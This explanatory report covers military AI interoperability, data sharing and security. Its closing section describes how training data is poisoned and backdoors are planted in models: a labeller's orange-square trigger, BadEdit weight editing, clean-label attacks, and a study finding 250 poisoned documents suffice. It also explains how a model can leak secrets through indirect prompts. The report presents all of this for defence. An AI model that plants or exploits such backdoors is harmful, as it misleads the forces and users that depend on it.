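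Dstl publishes free software that checks whether a component's messages comply. At one NATO counter-drone experiment, 17 sensor modules from different vendors connected to seven decision-making modules, in some cases with no integration time. Linking each sensor module separately to each decision-making module would have taken 119 links.

NATO has since adopted SAPIENT for counter-drone systems as a STANREC, a non-binding recommendation. Even so, Defence Online (2026) reports that adoption is making compliance a practical requirement for selling to allied forces. The article also describes a recent exercise in Romania, where about 500 people from Romania and other NATO members tested counter-drone equipment from several companies. This is a supplier's account, so it's better evidence that such tests take place than of how well the equipment performed.

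SAPIENT has also been used operationally, when Dutch forces protected the 2025 NATO summit in The Hague with compliant systems. The British government's *Security breach averted* credits the standard with helping them intercept "numerous" unauthorised drones. To judge reliability, a buyer would need to know how many got through.

Dstl's *SAPIENT Proto Files* describes SAPIENT as a "Flex" specification rather than a full British Standard. Its publisher can revise this type of specification quickly as needs change, which is one reason SAPIENT has kept up with technology. Version 2 lets sensors define new categories while the system is running, so the standard can serve underwater or chemical sensors as well as drone detectors. This flexibility also makes it harder to ensure that systems interpret messages the same way, because two makers can now send valid messages that use different names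 for the same thing.

In the United States, Congress has written modular open architecture into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, defence programmes must use it "to the maximum extent practicable", so that major components stay replaceable. Interfaces must either follow a widely supported standard or come with three things:

- a machine-readable description of how components pass values to each other
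- a machine-readable account of how the interface relates to existing standards
- documentation of what each field means

"Machine-readable" means software can use the description directly, without an engineer retyping it from a manual. Programmes must also verify that their interfaces comply. According to War on the Rocks, the defence act for 2026 strengthened the definition to require non-proprietary interfaces. The word "practicable" still gives programme offices considerable discretion.

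### When two detectors both report 80%

A detector is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Of all the objects it labels "launcher" with 80% confidence, 80% should be launchers. Suppose detector A is calibrated, but detector B, from another maker, is right about only half of the objects it labels "launcher" with 80% confidence. Both detectors send valid messages, and the officer sees the same 80% score from each.

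Now both detectors examine the same vehicle, and each reports 80%. In this example, half the vehicles in the area are launchers, and the detectors make their mistakes independently. A common way to merge the reports is to turn each score into odds and multiply the odds. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so two such scores give 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%.

B's report adds no information. Half the vehicles were launchers before B examined them, and half the vehicles that it scores at 80% are launchers, so its true odds are 1 to 1. The correct combined odds are therefore 4 × 1 = 4 to 1, which is still 80%. In 100 such cases, the display leads staff to expect about six mistakes, but there will be about 20. If the commander requires 90% before a target goes up the chain of command, the merged score will meet that requirement every time, even though the correct score is only 80%.

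Averaging the scores avoids the false 94%. But if only B detects a vehicle, the screen still shows 80%, even though the actual probability that a vehicle is there is about 50%.

A format standard can't detect this problem. Dstl defines the confidence in a SAPIENT classification as the probability that the object is of the stated type. That is the right definition, but B's maker is not meeting it. The detection message has no field for evidence of how often such scores prove correct, and a format check will accept a score of 0.8 from either maker.

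A force can correct this by running B on images with known answers and replacing its 80% score with the measured rate of 50%. With 100 cases scored at 80%, the measured rate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, and narrowing that to five points takes about 400 cases. A force may not have that many pictures of rare equipment.

A well-calibrated detector can lose its calibration when it moves to a new area. If only one vehicle in ten there is a launcher, and detector A responds to each type of vehicle just as before, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. When A reports 80%, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher are then 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A calibration standard would therefore have to record where and when the maker measured the scores, and how common each type of object was. The receiving force would still need a quick way to recheck the scores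 on arrival.

The value of a second report also depends on how independent the detectors are. If B were a copy of A, both would make the same mistakes, and B's report would add nothing even though both detectors were calibrated. SAPIENT partly addresses this with an optional field where a fusion node lists the detections it combined, so other systems can avoid counting the same report twice. That list doesn't show whether two makers trained their models on the same photographs. Research money is better spent on easy recalibration during deployment and ways to find shared errors than on another message format.

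### Who defines the categories

Besides the meaning of scores, systems have to share an ontology, which is a structured set of categories and relationships. Command platforms depend on it to recognise, for example, that a radar track and a satellite image show the same ship. In many platforms, the supplier writes the ontology.

Kamien (2026) argues in *The U.S. Military Risks Letting Contractors Define How It Sees the Battlefield* that modular open architecture doesn't solve this problem. Two platforms can exchange data perfectly and still use different definitions of "readiness" or "threat", which their makers own and can change without notice. For example, a supplier might set the threshold for "pre-crisis signalling" using one adversary's habits. If a different adversary then moved its forces in a way that an experienced analyst recognised as preparation for an attack, the platform could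 still show no warning. The analyst couldn't show the commander which of the platform's assumptions were wrong because the definitions are proprietary.

Kamien runs a company that sells intelligence and wargaming products to national security clients, and declares an interest in who wins defence contracts. Kamien also slightly understates the law, which provides for documentation of what interface fields mean. But Kamien is right that a field's description covers what passes between two systems, while the rule that marked a unit "ready" may sit deep inside one of them.

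Military definitions are hard to write for software because doctrine writers deliberately leave room for judgement, whereas software needs a precise rule. The Joint Doctrine Ontology, a project in the 2010s, met this problem when it translated official US military definitions into a form that software could use, although it worked as a demonstration. Kamien wants a board of operators, intelligence officers, engineers and outside scholars to choose the rules, instead of a supplier's programmers.

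Facts also go out of date. A database may list a building as a military facility after it has become a school. Kamien suggests that every such record should include the date it was last checked and a date after which it must be checked again before anyone uses it for an operational decision. This rule is an attractive place to start because allies could adopt it without agreeing on a whole ontology.

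Congress took a first step in the 2026 defence act, which sets up a working group on data ontologies for the whole Department of Defense (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Kamien points out that the new arrangements do not yet cover the command platforms that most need them.

Loose vocabulary causes similar trouble among people. Industry executives who declare a commercial interest complain in War on the Rocks that vendors call anything from an advanced autopilot to a fully independent system "autonomous". INSS's *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* gives the example of a system that is called "autonomous" but depends on remote control, which leads commanders to overestimate how well it will work when the enemy jams the link. *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible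 AI-military integration* (Warner and Romansky, 2026) calls for common terms across services, agencies and countries.

### Exchanging the models themselves

Moving a model from one machine to another requires a common file format and suitable hardware. The new machine's camera has to supply images with a similar resolution and the same colour bands as those the model was trained on, and its computer has to run the model fast enough. If one of these is wrong, the model may still load and produce confident labels, so the problem may go unnoticed.

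The most developed American standard in this area is the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which the US Air Force uses for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. It separates the software that carries out the mission, or "AI pilot", from the software that keeps the aircraft safely in the air. The government owns the interface between them, so it can buy the AI pilot and the airframe from different companies and update one without changing the other.

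The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reported the first results in February 2026. Software from RTX Collins had begun semi-autonomous flights on General Atomics' YFQ-42, and software from Shield AI had begun them on Anduril's YFQ-44. These flights did not prove that the two programs were interchangeable, because each was paired with only one aircraft, but later flights came closer to showing this. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* collects reports that both programs have now flown on both aircraft, and that a YFQ-44 switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's during a single flight.

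These results are strong evidence that the interface works but weaker evidence about performance, since a program that flies a second aircraft safely may still use worse tactics with it. A fuller test would compare the success rates of each combination of software and airframe on the same missions.

When countries exchange AI models, they must also deal with differences in training data and security rules. In April 2023 Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, partners in the AUKUS security pact, tested such exchanges at Upavon in England. They flew a mixed swarm of drones alongside ground vehicles and used AI models to detect and track military targets in real time. The teams retrained models in flight and exchanged them between the three countries' drones. The governments called both the retraining and the exchange world firsts. The trial showed that allies can exchange models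 quickly, but the governments' announcement gave no accuracy figures from before and after an exchange, so it is unclear how much accuracy a model loses when it moves to another country's drone.

NATO took a different route in March 2025, when it bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations. The purchase took about six months from stating the requirement to signing the contract, much less time than a new standard usually takes. Officers from many countries can now work in one product, so fewer formats need translating. But national systems still have to connect to it, and the alliance depends on Palantir for changes. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) points out that even the US Army licenses Maven from Palantir and does not own it. Buying one platform quickly makes its users interoperable,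 but it leaves the buyer with less bargaining power later, for instance in a dispute with the supplier.

### Whose rules apply

Even if the connection, messages, definitions and models all work, allies may still disagree about who can authorise an attack. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) imagines three countries whose systems form one chain from sensor to weapon. One requires a person to approve each attack, another allows autonomous attacks inside an area approved beforehand, and the third treats the same action as routine self-defence that needs no specific approval. NATO's principles of responsible use call for each country to be accountable, but do not settle whose rule applies when their systems act together within a second.

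Countries differ on how much human control autonomous weapons need. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a deliberately flexible standard, while the 2021 coalition agreement of Germany's previous government rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control. It is also unclear who is responsible for a strike. It could be the country that owns the weapon, the country whose sensor found the target, or the commander who configured the network.

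Coalitions have long dealt with different national rules, usually through written limits on what each country's troops may do, which commanders apply case by case. But Oktenli argues that autonomous systems are meant to act faster than a commander can, so a country could find out afterwards that it had taken part in a strike its own rules forbid. Oktenli accepts that this is not yet a crisis.

Under the proposed remedy, each country declares its threshold in a form that software can read, the shared system applies the strictest threshold by default and records which one it applied, and the allies rehearse disagreements in exercises. The records and rehearsals require few resources and would be useful in any coalition. Defaulting to the strictest threshold is more contentious because it lets the most cautious member decide for everyone. If a person must approve each shot at an incoming missile,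 the system might not fire in time. Allies could reduce that problem by declaring separate thresholds for shooting down missiles and for attacking people.

### Relying on an ally's tests

Testing the same product in a dozen countries is expensive, so allies have good reason to share the work. Many of the necessary agreements already exist. In 2021, Stanley-Lockman counted US test agreements with 11 countries, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, as well as a joint programme with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agreements let one country pay to use another's test sites as needed, which avoids long negotiations over a common facility. They also let the Pentagon send staff to work at foreign sites.

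A US programme that tests allies' equipment offers a precedent from outside AI, having led to purchases in 280 projects over 40 years. AI is harder to test because of distribution shift, and Stanley-Lockman warns that a good result at one test site does not guarantee the same performance elsewhere.

How far one ally can rely on another's results depends on the kind of result. A check that messages follow the agreed format should hold anywhere if the software version is the same. An accuracy result applies only partly to new conditions. If an American team has tested a detector on desert images, Norway can use those results to look for general faults but still needs its own tests in snow. One country's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable doesn't apply to another, because each country answers for its own use of force.

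For an ally to reuse a test result, the testers have to share the exact model version, the test conditions, the number of cases and the failures. Some of this information may be secret. Testing in another country is still useful because predictable performance at an unfamiliar site, with different cameras and terrain, is better evidence of robustness than another pass on the same home test.

### Open on paper

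GAO's review found mixed compliance with the law among American programmes. Of the 20 programmes, 14 reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, but none had formally compared its costs and benefits. By August 2026 the Pentagon had carried out three of GAO's 14 recommendations. In June 2026 an official told GAO that the department plans to stop setting modularity requirements in policy and rely instead on a clear expectation from its leaders. That plan is somewhat at odds with Hegseth's order in January that buyers insist on open architectures, because an expectation is harder to enforce than a written requirement.

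Programmes also tend to leave verification too late. In a 2023 review, GAO found that most programmes reported an open design but did not consistently plan to verify it before important steps such as the start of production. A supplier may then build the interface wrongly into hundreds of vehicles before anyone checks it.

Developers often struggle even to get hold of the standards. McLean describes specifications scattered across separate websites and classification levels, some of which require a government sponsor to access. An engineer in North Carolina and a data officer in the Pacific may solve the same problem twice because neither can find the other's work. The Pentagon's official library has historically published its standards as PDFs, which people can read but software can't use directly. By contrast, one interface for command systems spread widely after its owners published it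 as code.

McLean concludes that the gap is more a problem of coordination than of technology or money. This is largely true of connections and message formats, so sponsors should be wary of paying for research where someone only needs to publish a file. It is less true of calibration and of moving models between countries, for which nobody yet has a cheap and reliable method.

Getting proprietary platforms to work together depends more on contracts than on research. Toh notes that Congress told US intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms that favour interoperability, but did not require anyone to use them. Toh also cites a memo in which the US Army's chief technology officer called a new battlefield communications system, built by Anduril, Palantir and others, a "black box". The army says it has since dealt with the faults. A buyer has most influence before signing, and could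 use it to make payment depend on a trial. In the trial, a rival's component would replace the supplier's own, and the two systems would exchange realistic messages, including some that are late, contradictory or wrong.

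## Sharing military data without exposing it

A force that has connected its systems still has to decide who may see the information that passes between them. AI makes this harder because models need data from many sources. A detector trained on one service's footage may fail on another's, and an assistant can answer only from documents it can search. But armed forces deliberately divide up their data. Classification levels such as Secret restrict access according to how much harm a leak would do. Within a level, the office that owns a dataset may give access only to people who need it for their work, and allies often share intelligence on condition that the recipient does not pass it on.

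As a result, a force can own a good model and still be unable to use it. In GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*, Robert Shaffer, a senior intelligence official at US Space Command, says the difficulty is putting AI in the right enclave (a separately secured network) and giving it access to the material it needs there.

Pooling data that looks harmless can reveal secrets. Suppose an enemy wants to know which of 64 battalions is about to deploy. Leave records show that 16 have cancelled leave, orders for winter clothing narrow the list to four, and port bookings narrow it to one. Many organisations give a merged file the highest classification of any of its parts. Because none of these records is secret, that rule would leave the merged file unclassified even though it reveals a secret deployment. Staff also can't check every combination in advance,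 since 1,000 documents make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. A model that searches all the documents can quickly combine the clues for anyone who has access to it, including a spy.

### From the catalogue to the log

The first control is a catalogue that lists the datasets a force holds, who owns them and how to ask for access. It lets people find a dataset without seeing its contents. Some entries are revealing in themselves, such as one for a dataset of a particular submarine's engine noise, so parts of the catalogue need their own restrictions.

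Each item then needs a label that software can read. NATO defines the format in a standardisation agreement, STANAG 4774. *STANAG 4774 / 4778 Classification Labels*, a product guide, describes a label as holding a policy identifier, a classification level, and any categories or caveats. The policy identifier shows whose rules apply. A caveat might limit a file to readers from three named countries.

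When someone asks for the file, software compares the label with that person's clearance. According to Isode (2023), a company that sells labelling software, a separate policy file controls the comparison and lists "equivalences", which translate another organisation's labels into local ones. Coalitions depend on these translations. The US intelligence agencies, for instance, have their own format, set out in ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata*. A wrong equivalence can mistakenly give or block access to every file with that marking.

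A companion agreement, STANAG 4778, covers how to attach a label to a file, which matters because someone could otherwise swap the label for another. In a strong version, software computes a digital signature over the file and label together, and changing either one makes the signature fail. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers methods "of various types and strengths", so buyers should ask which one a product uses. A signature can't detect a label that was wrong from the start. Isode (2026) reports that NATO is moving to make the label format mandatory, which should help software read labels but won't make staff more careful in choosing them.

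Zero trust is a security design in which being inside the network does not by itself give a user access to anything. For every request, the system checks who is asking, from what device, and whether the label allows it. A junior clerk can use an agent that has its own broad account to fetch files the clerk could not open directly, so the agent should work with the permissions of the person it is serving. The force also has to know which models are running. US Strategic Command is setting up a registry of AI models and wants a way to track who has access to them, according to GovCIO Media.

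Encryption protects stored and transmitted files from people who lack the key. A model normally has to work on decrypted data, though some processors can hide their memory from whoever runs the computer. Neither measure stops an authorised user from requesting more data than they should.

Moving data between networks requires a guard, a device or program that inspects whatever crosses. Sending unclassified weather data up to a secret network is fairly safe, and one-way hardware can ensure that nothing comes back. Sending data down is riskier. The guard reads the label, confirms that the file has the expected format, and may hold it for a person to review. It can check a fixed-format report of a vehicle's position field by field, but it can't reliably determine whether a paragraph of prose reveals a source.

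Finally, the system logs who opened which files and when. If an account that usually opens 30 files a day opens 5,000, security staff can see this in the log and stop it. After a breach, they can use the log to work out what the intruder saw. Without it, they have to assume the intruder saw everything the account could reach.

### An assistant that searches two levels

Suppose a logistics officer, cleared only for Restricted material, asks an AI assistant which bridge a convoy should use on Thursday. A Restricted engineering report lists the north bridge as open and strong enough. A Secret report, based on an intercepted call, states that the enemy plans to destroy the bridge that morning.

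Developers could train the model on both reports and tell it not to reveal Secret facts. But training blends the reports into millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and the model may withhold the fact when asked directly but reveal it when asked for a poem about the bridge. If it withholds the fact in 99.9% of attempts, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 1,000 attempts is 63%. A force should therefore classify a model at least as highly as the most secret data used to train it.

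The developers could instead leave the Secret report out of training and let the assistant search for it when needed. The search tool puts both reports into the model's input, along with an instruction to use the Secret one but not quote it. The same weakness remains, because the secret is in the input and only the model's behaviour protects it. Even if the model always follows the instruction, its advice may reveal that the secret exists. If the assistant recommends a longer route over the south bridge and can't explain why, the officer can guess that there is secret information about the north one.

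A safer design filters reports at retrieval. The search tool compares each report's label with the officer's clearance before passing anything to the model, so the Secret report never enters the input and clever wording can't extract it. ODNI's *REST Service Encoding Specification for Security Markings* describes access points that filter data this way, using the markings on each portion of a document and the user's credentials. Engineers can also test the filter on every combination of label and clearance, but they can't test a language model on every possible question.

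Filtering depends on correct labels, and it doesn't stop a user from inferring sensitive information by combining files that are harmless on their own. Developers also have to prevent indirect leaks, such as a message that "two results are hidden" or a stored answer that the assistant wrote for someone with a higher clearance.

The filter also hides the warning from the assistant, which then sends the convoy to the north bridge. One remedy, which predates AI, is for intelligence staff to write a "tearline", a version of a report that is safe to release at a lower level, such as "avoid the north bridge from Wednesday". A person who understands the source decides whether the warning would expose it. Software could draft tearlines and flag urgent ones, and research on that may save more lives than research on stopping models from revealing secrets.

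### Training a model without moving the data

Sometimes the owners of data can't release it at all but would still like a better model. Federated learning lets them train one together while the data stays where it is:

1. A central server sends the current model to each site.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data.
3. Each site returns the changes to the model's numbers, called an update.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to sites with more data, and starts again.

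Suppose one ally with 1,000 images proposes raising a number in the model by 0.2, and another with 3,000 images proposes lowering it by 0.1. They send the server these changes and their image counts, but not the images. The server calculates the weighted average, (0.2 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 3,000) ÷ 4,000 = −0.025, and lowers the number by 0.025.

Sharing model updates instead of files protects the files from interception and from a careless partner, but the updates can still reveal what the files contain. In the simplest case, a site trains on one picture, and the first layer of the model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds a constant. During training, each weight changes in proportion to an error term times the pixel's value, and the constant changes in proportion to the error term alone. If a weight changes by 0.4 and the constant by 0.5, the pixel's value was 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Repeating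 the division for every weight rebuilds the picture. Averaging over many pictures makes this much harder, though researchers have recovered recognisable images from small batches.

An update can also reveal what an ally has photographed without revealing the pictures themselves. If one ally's update makes the model much better at recognising a new submarine, the others can infer that this ally has pictures of it.

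The two main defences are secure aggregation and differential privacy. In secure aggregation, pairs of sites add random numbers to their updates that cancel out when summed (one adds 7, the other subtracts 7), so the server sees only the total. In differential privacy, each site limits the size of its update and the system adds noise, which hides the effect of any one example but makes the model less accurate. Hiding individual updates also makes it harder to spot a site that is tampering with the training.

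Poor battlefield links are a major reason to use federated learning. The Department of Defense slides *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy* call "continuous, defended, federated learning" critical where an enemy disrupts communications, because it reduces the need to gather data in one place. How much transmission time it saves depends on the size of the model. Over a link that carries one megabit per second, sending 10,000 images of five megabytes each would take more than four and a half days. An update to a small detector with 10 million numbers, at four bytes each, would take about five minutes, and 100 rounds in both directions would take about 18 hours. But an update to a language model with 70 billion numbers, at two bytes each, would take 13 days to send, so the sites would have to train and send only a small add-on.

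If a site loses its connection partway through a round, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the other sites must send extra messages to correct the total. The units cut off most often may also be those in the heaviest fighting, in which case a model that keeps missing their updates would learn mainly from units in quieter places.

### The American push for access

The Pentagon's current rules on access go back to five "Data Decrees" from May 2021. Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021) orders the department to:

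- share as much data as possible and treat all of it as belonging to the whole department
- publish it in a common catalogue
- provide interfaces that outside software can use
- store it in ways that don't tie it to particular hardware or software
- protect it with secure log-ins, access management, encryption and monitoring

Four of the decrees make data easier to find and use, and the fifth covers nearly every control described above.

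In January 2026 Hegseth told the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to enforce them. (GovCIO Media reports that the department has since renamed it the Super Intelligence Office.) Every part of the department had 30 days to hand over its data catalogues, and intelligence data was to get parallel treatment. The Department of War says the office can order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, "consistent with security guidelines". Any office that refuses must justify its refusal within seven days to the under secretary for research and engineering, who either resolves the dispute or passes it to the deputy secretary.

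A second memo that day turns Advana, the department's main analytics system, into a War Data Platform that will give agents and other software standard, secure access to data. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects the changes to expose contractors' systems more directly to the department's data and logging demands.

In June, Memorandum 11 ordered the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) to start joint exchanges of AI data and models, accessible across several enclaves. The White House gave them 120 days, which ended on 3 October. Sharing models requires the same care as sharing files, because a model trained on secret data may reveal that data. The memorandum's public text sets no rule for classifying models.

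Hegseth justifies this by arguing that the US military has two decades of operational data that no rival can match, but cannot use much of it. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes him calling data "stranded" in separate programs and databases, and "data hoarding" a national security risk. His argument has a lot of merit. An official who releases a file that later leaks may lose their career, but nobody traces a failed mission back to a dataset that an office declined to share. Requiring officials to explain why they won't share data helps correct that imbalance.

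The security objection is partly that risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each account has a one in 10,000 chance per year of being stolen by an enemy, a dataset open to 500 people would be breached once every 20 years on average, and one open to 100,000 people would be breached ten times a year. Checking clearances doesn't remove this risk, since the stolen accounts belong to cleared people. A seven-day deadline also leaves little time to work out what a dataset would reveal when combined with others.

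Both arguments can be right, because the damage depends on how much each account can open. One stolen password exposes all the data if every account has full access, but ten expose at most 10% if each account can open only the 1% its owner needs. The force as a whole can therefore have broad access while each person has narrow access, but only if the labels, checks and logs work. The seven-day rule could sensibly be extended to require an equally prompt written justification for very large releases.

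### What the US Army found in its own prototype

Adding those controls late can result in a "black box" like the one the army's technology chief complained about in 2025. It was a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril led the work under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and others as partners, and boasted that a prototype was in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award.

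Gabriele Chiulli, the army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, assessed it in a memo dated 5 September 2025. *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau) first reported on the memo, and *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025) gives the details. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the army had not checked for security. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 flaws still to assess. "We cannot control who sees what," Chiulli wrote, and concluded that an enemy could probably gain lasting access undetected.

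Anduril replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the main complaint, because a platform with flawless code can still let every user open every file. Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the army rank and reduce the risks.

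Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the army has since begun putting every application through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system, and that security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences alongside its field tests. In June 2026 the army put Anduril in charge of NGC2's common data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

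Scans mainly find flawed code, so they help most with the problem of unchecked applications. To show that the army has fixed access control, testers would have to log in as ordinary users, try to open files they shouldn't see, and confirm that the log recorded each attempt. The memo is partly a success, since security reviews are meant to find such faults in prototypes. The review worked because an official had the authority to call the system "very high risk" in writing. Hegseth's strategy now lists security authorisations among the "blockers" to remove, and a programme that speeds them up should keep officials' authority to give such warnings.

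### Weaknesses in the encryption itself

Encryption protects data on every link and disk, but in December 2026 the security of one part of it, public-key cryptography, became less certain. Two computers that connect securely usually scramble their messages with a shared secret key. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on that key over an open line, and it also produces the digital signatures that tie labels to files. Someone who breaks it may be able to read the messages or forge a label.

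Researchers expect large quantum computers to break today's public-key methods eventually, and the US standards body NIST has published "post-quantum" replacements. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to switch to them faster. It told them to make an inventory of public-key algorithms, modernise the systems that issue and check digital certificates, identify equipment that can't be updated, and adopt a newer protocol for secure connections (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an earlier executive order moved the deadline for the whole federal government from 2035 to 2030.

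Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, whose 2 December announcement referred to these discoveries. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public, but both companies have brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

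There is some doubt about the new standards too. Two of them rely on lattices, a type of mathematics that Anthropic has examined in separate papers. The joint statement makes clear that the newly disclosed weaknesses are unrelated to those papers, although Otto had linked the NSA's call to them. The papers describe a method that slightly weakens the mathematics without breaking the standards in practice, and Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the two standards over the long run. A force should therefore buy equipment whose encryption it can replace more than once.

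Delaying the move to quantum-resistant encryption is riskier for armed forces than for most users because their information must stay secret for longer. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An enemy can store a message now and read it once a method becomes available. If a submarine design must stay secret until 2046 but is sent over an old link in 2026, replacing the link in 2030 does not protect any copy an enemy has already collected. The NSA also warns that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

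Hurrying is also risky. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wants organisations with sensitive data to speed up but advises most users to take a "measured approach". In a coalition, both ends of a link have to support the new algorithms. A force that switches before its allies must either lose the connection or keep using the old method with them, which leaves the data it sends that way no safer than before.

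## Protecting training data and models from tampering and theft

Encryption and access checks stop outsiders from reading a force's data, but they do little about a labelling contractor who has permission to change the data, or a fault already present in a model when the force buys it. Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Its most troublesome result is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a mark on a vehicle or a phrase in a document. An opponent may also want to steal a copy of the model to find out in advance which disguises will fool it.

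### Where tampering can happen

Developers pretrain large models on a very large collection of data, then fine-tune them on a much smaller set for one job. The table covers the process from collecting the first photograph or document to updating the model in service.

| Stage | Who could tamper | What they would gain | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Anyone who can edit a public web page, or an enemy who stages scenes for a drone to film | Examples of their choice in the training set | A record of each item's source |
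| Labelling | A contractor's employee | A wrong answer for one type of object | A second person who labels the items independently |
| Pretraining | Authors of public text, or the developer's staff | A backdoor in every product built on the model | The developer's own filters (the buyer can only test the result) |
| Fine-tuning | Data suppliers, staff, or an ally who contributes data | A backdoor aimed at one military task | Comparison with the model before fine-tuning |
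| Delivery | Whoever controls the download site, or an insider | An altered model, or malicious code on the buyer's computer | A digital signature, and a file format that cannot carry code |
| Updates | All of the above | Another chance after the model has passed its tests | The same checks again for every version |

Pretraining is the stage of development that buyers can see least of. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public datasets and ready-made models that developers start from. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is their final report on TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors at IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. One threat they considered was an attacker who downloads an open model, adds a backdoor by fine-tuning, and re-uploads it under a similar name.

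Attackers can also plant a backdoor after training. Reese and colleagues describe a method called BadEdit, which edits a language model's weights directly and needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The triggers often had a success rate near 100%, and the model lost almost none of its normal ability. Militaries therefore have to protect the finished model file from tampering, even if they have inspected every training example.

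### A backdoor in a vehicle detector

Suppose a force has 20,000 labelled photographs, including 2,000 of rocket launchers, and an employee of the labelling firm works for the enemy. The attack takes four steps:

1. The employee picks 200 launcher photographs, adds a small orange square to each vehicle and changes the label to "timber lorry".
2. During training, these pictures adjust the model's numbers so that an orange square makes "timber lorry" more likely. The other 1,800 launchers have no square, so the model also learns to recognise launchers normally.
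3. The force tests the detector on new photographs, none of which shows a launcher with an orange square. It does as well as an honest detector and goes into service.
4. The enemy paints orange squares on its launchers.

The test would be no better if the force took its test photographs from the same collection. About 1% of them would show the square, but those labels would be wrong too, so the test would count "timber lorry" as a correct answer. A different firm needs to label the test photographs.

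Cruder poisoning is easier to notice. If the employee had mislabelled launchers at random, the detector would also have missed ordinary launchers in the test.

TrojAI's organisers planted backdoors in image models in much the same way, by adding a trigger to some pictures and changing their labels. Reese and colleagues also review subtler attacks. In a semantic backdoor, the trigger is something already in the scene, such as a red car, so the attacker changes only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels correct and alters the pictures too slightly for a person to notice, so checking labels doesn't stop it as it does the orange-square attack.

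### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in the training data matters much more than their percentage. Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage, which made large models seem safer because even 0.1% of a huge collection is more text than most attackers could plant.

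A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each training set and ran every combination three times. An attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

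The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents in the training data but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Spot checks would almost certainly miss the poisoned documents at that concentration. The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, and an inspector who reads 10,000 of them at random has about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents.

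Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team taught an existing model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. The fine-tuning result matters more to armed forces than the pretraining result because they do much of their own fine-tuning and often buy the data for it.

The study rules out relying on a large dataset to dilute poisoned pages, but it does not show that 250 web pages could compromise a military assistant. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and making an agent leak files in particular circumstances may take more examples. A related backdoor slowly weakened when the team trained the model further on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through, and their largest model is small by current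 standards.

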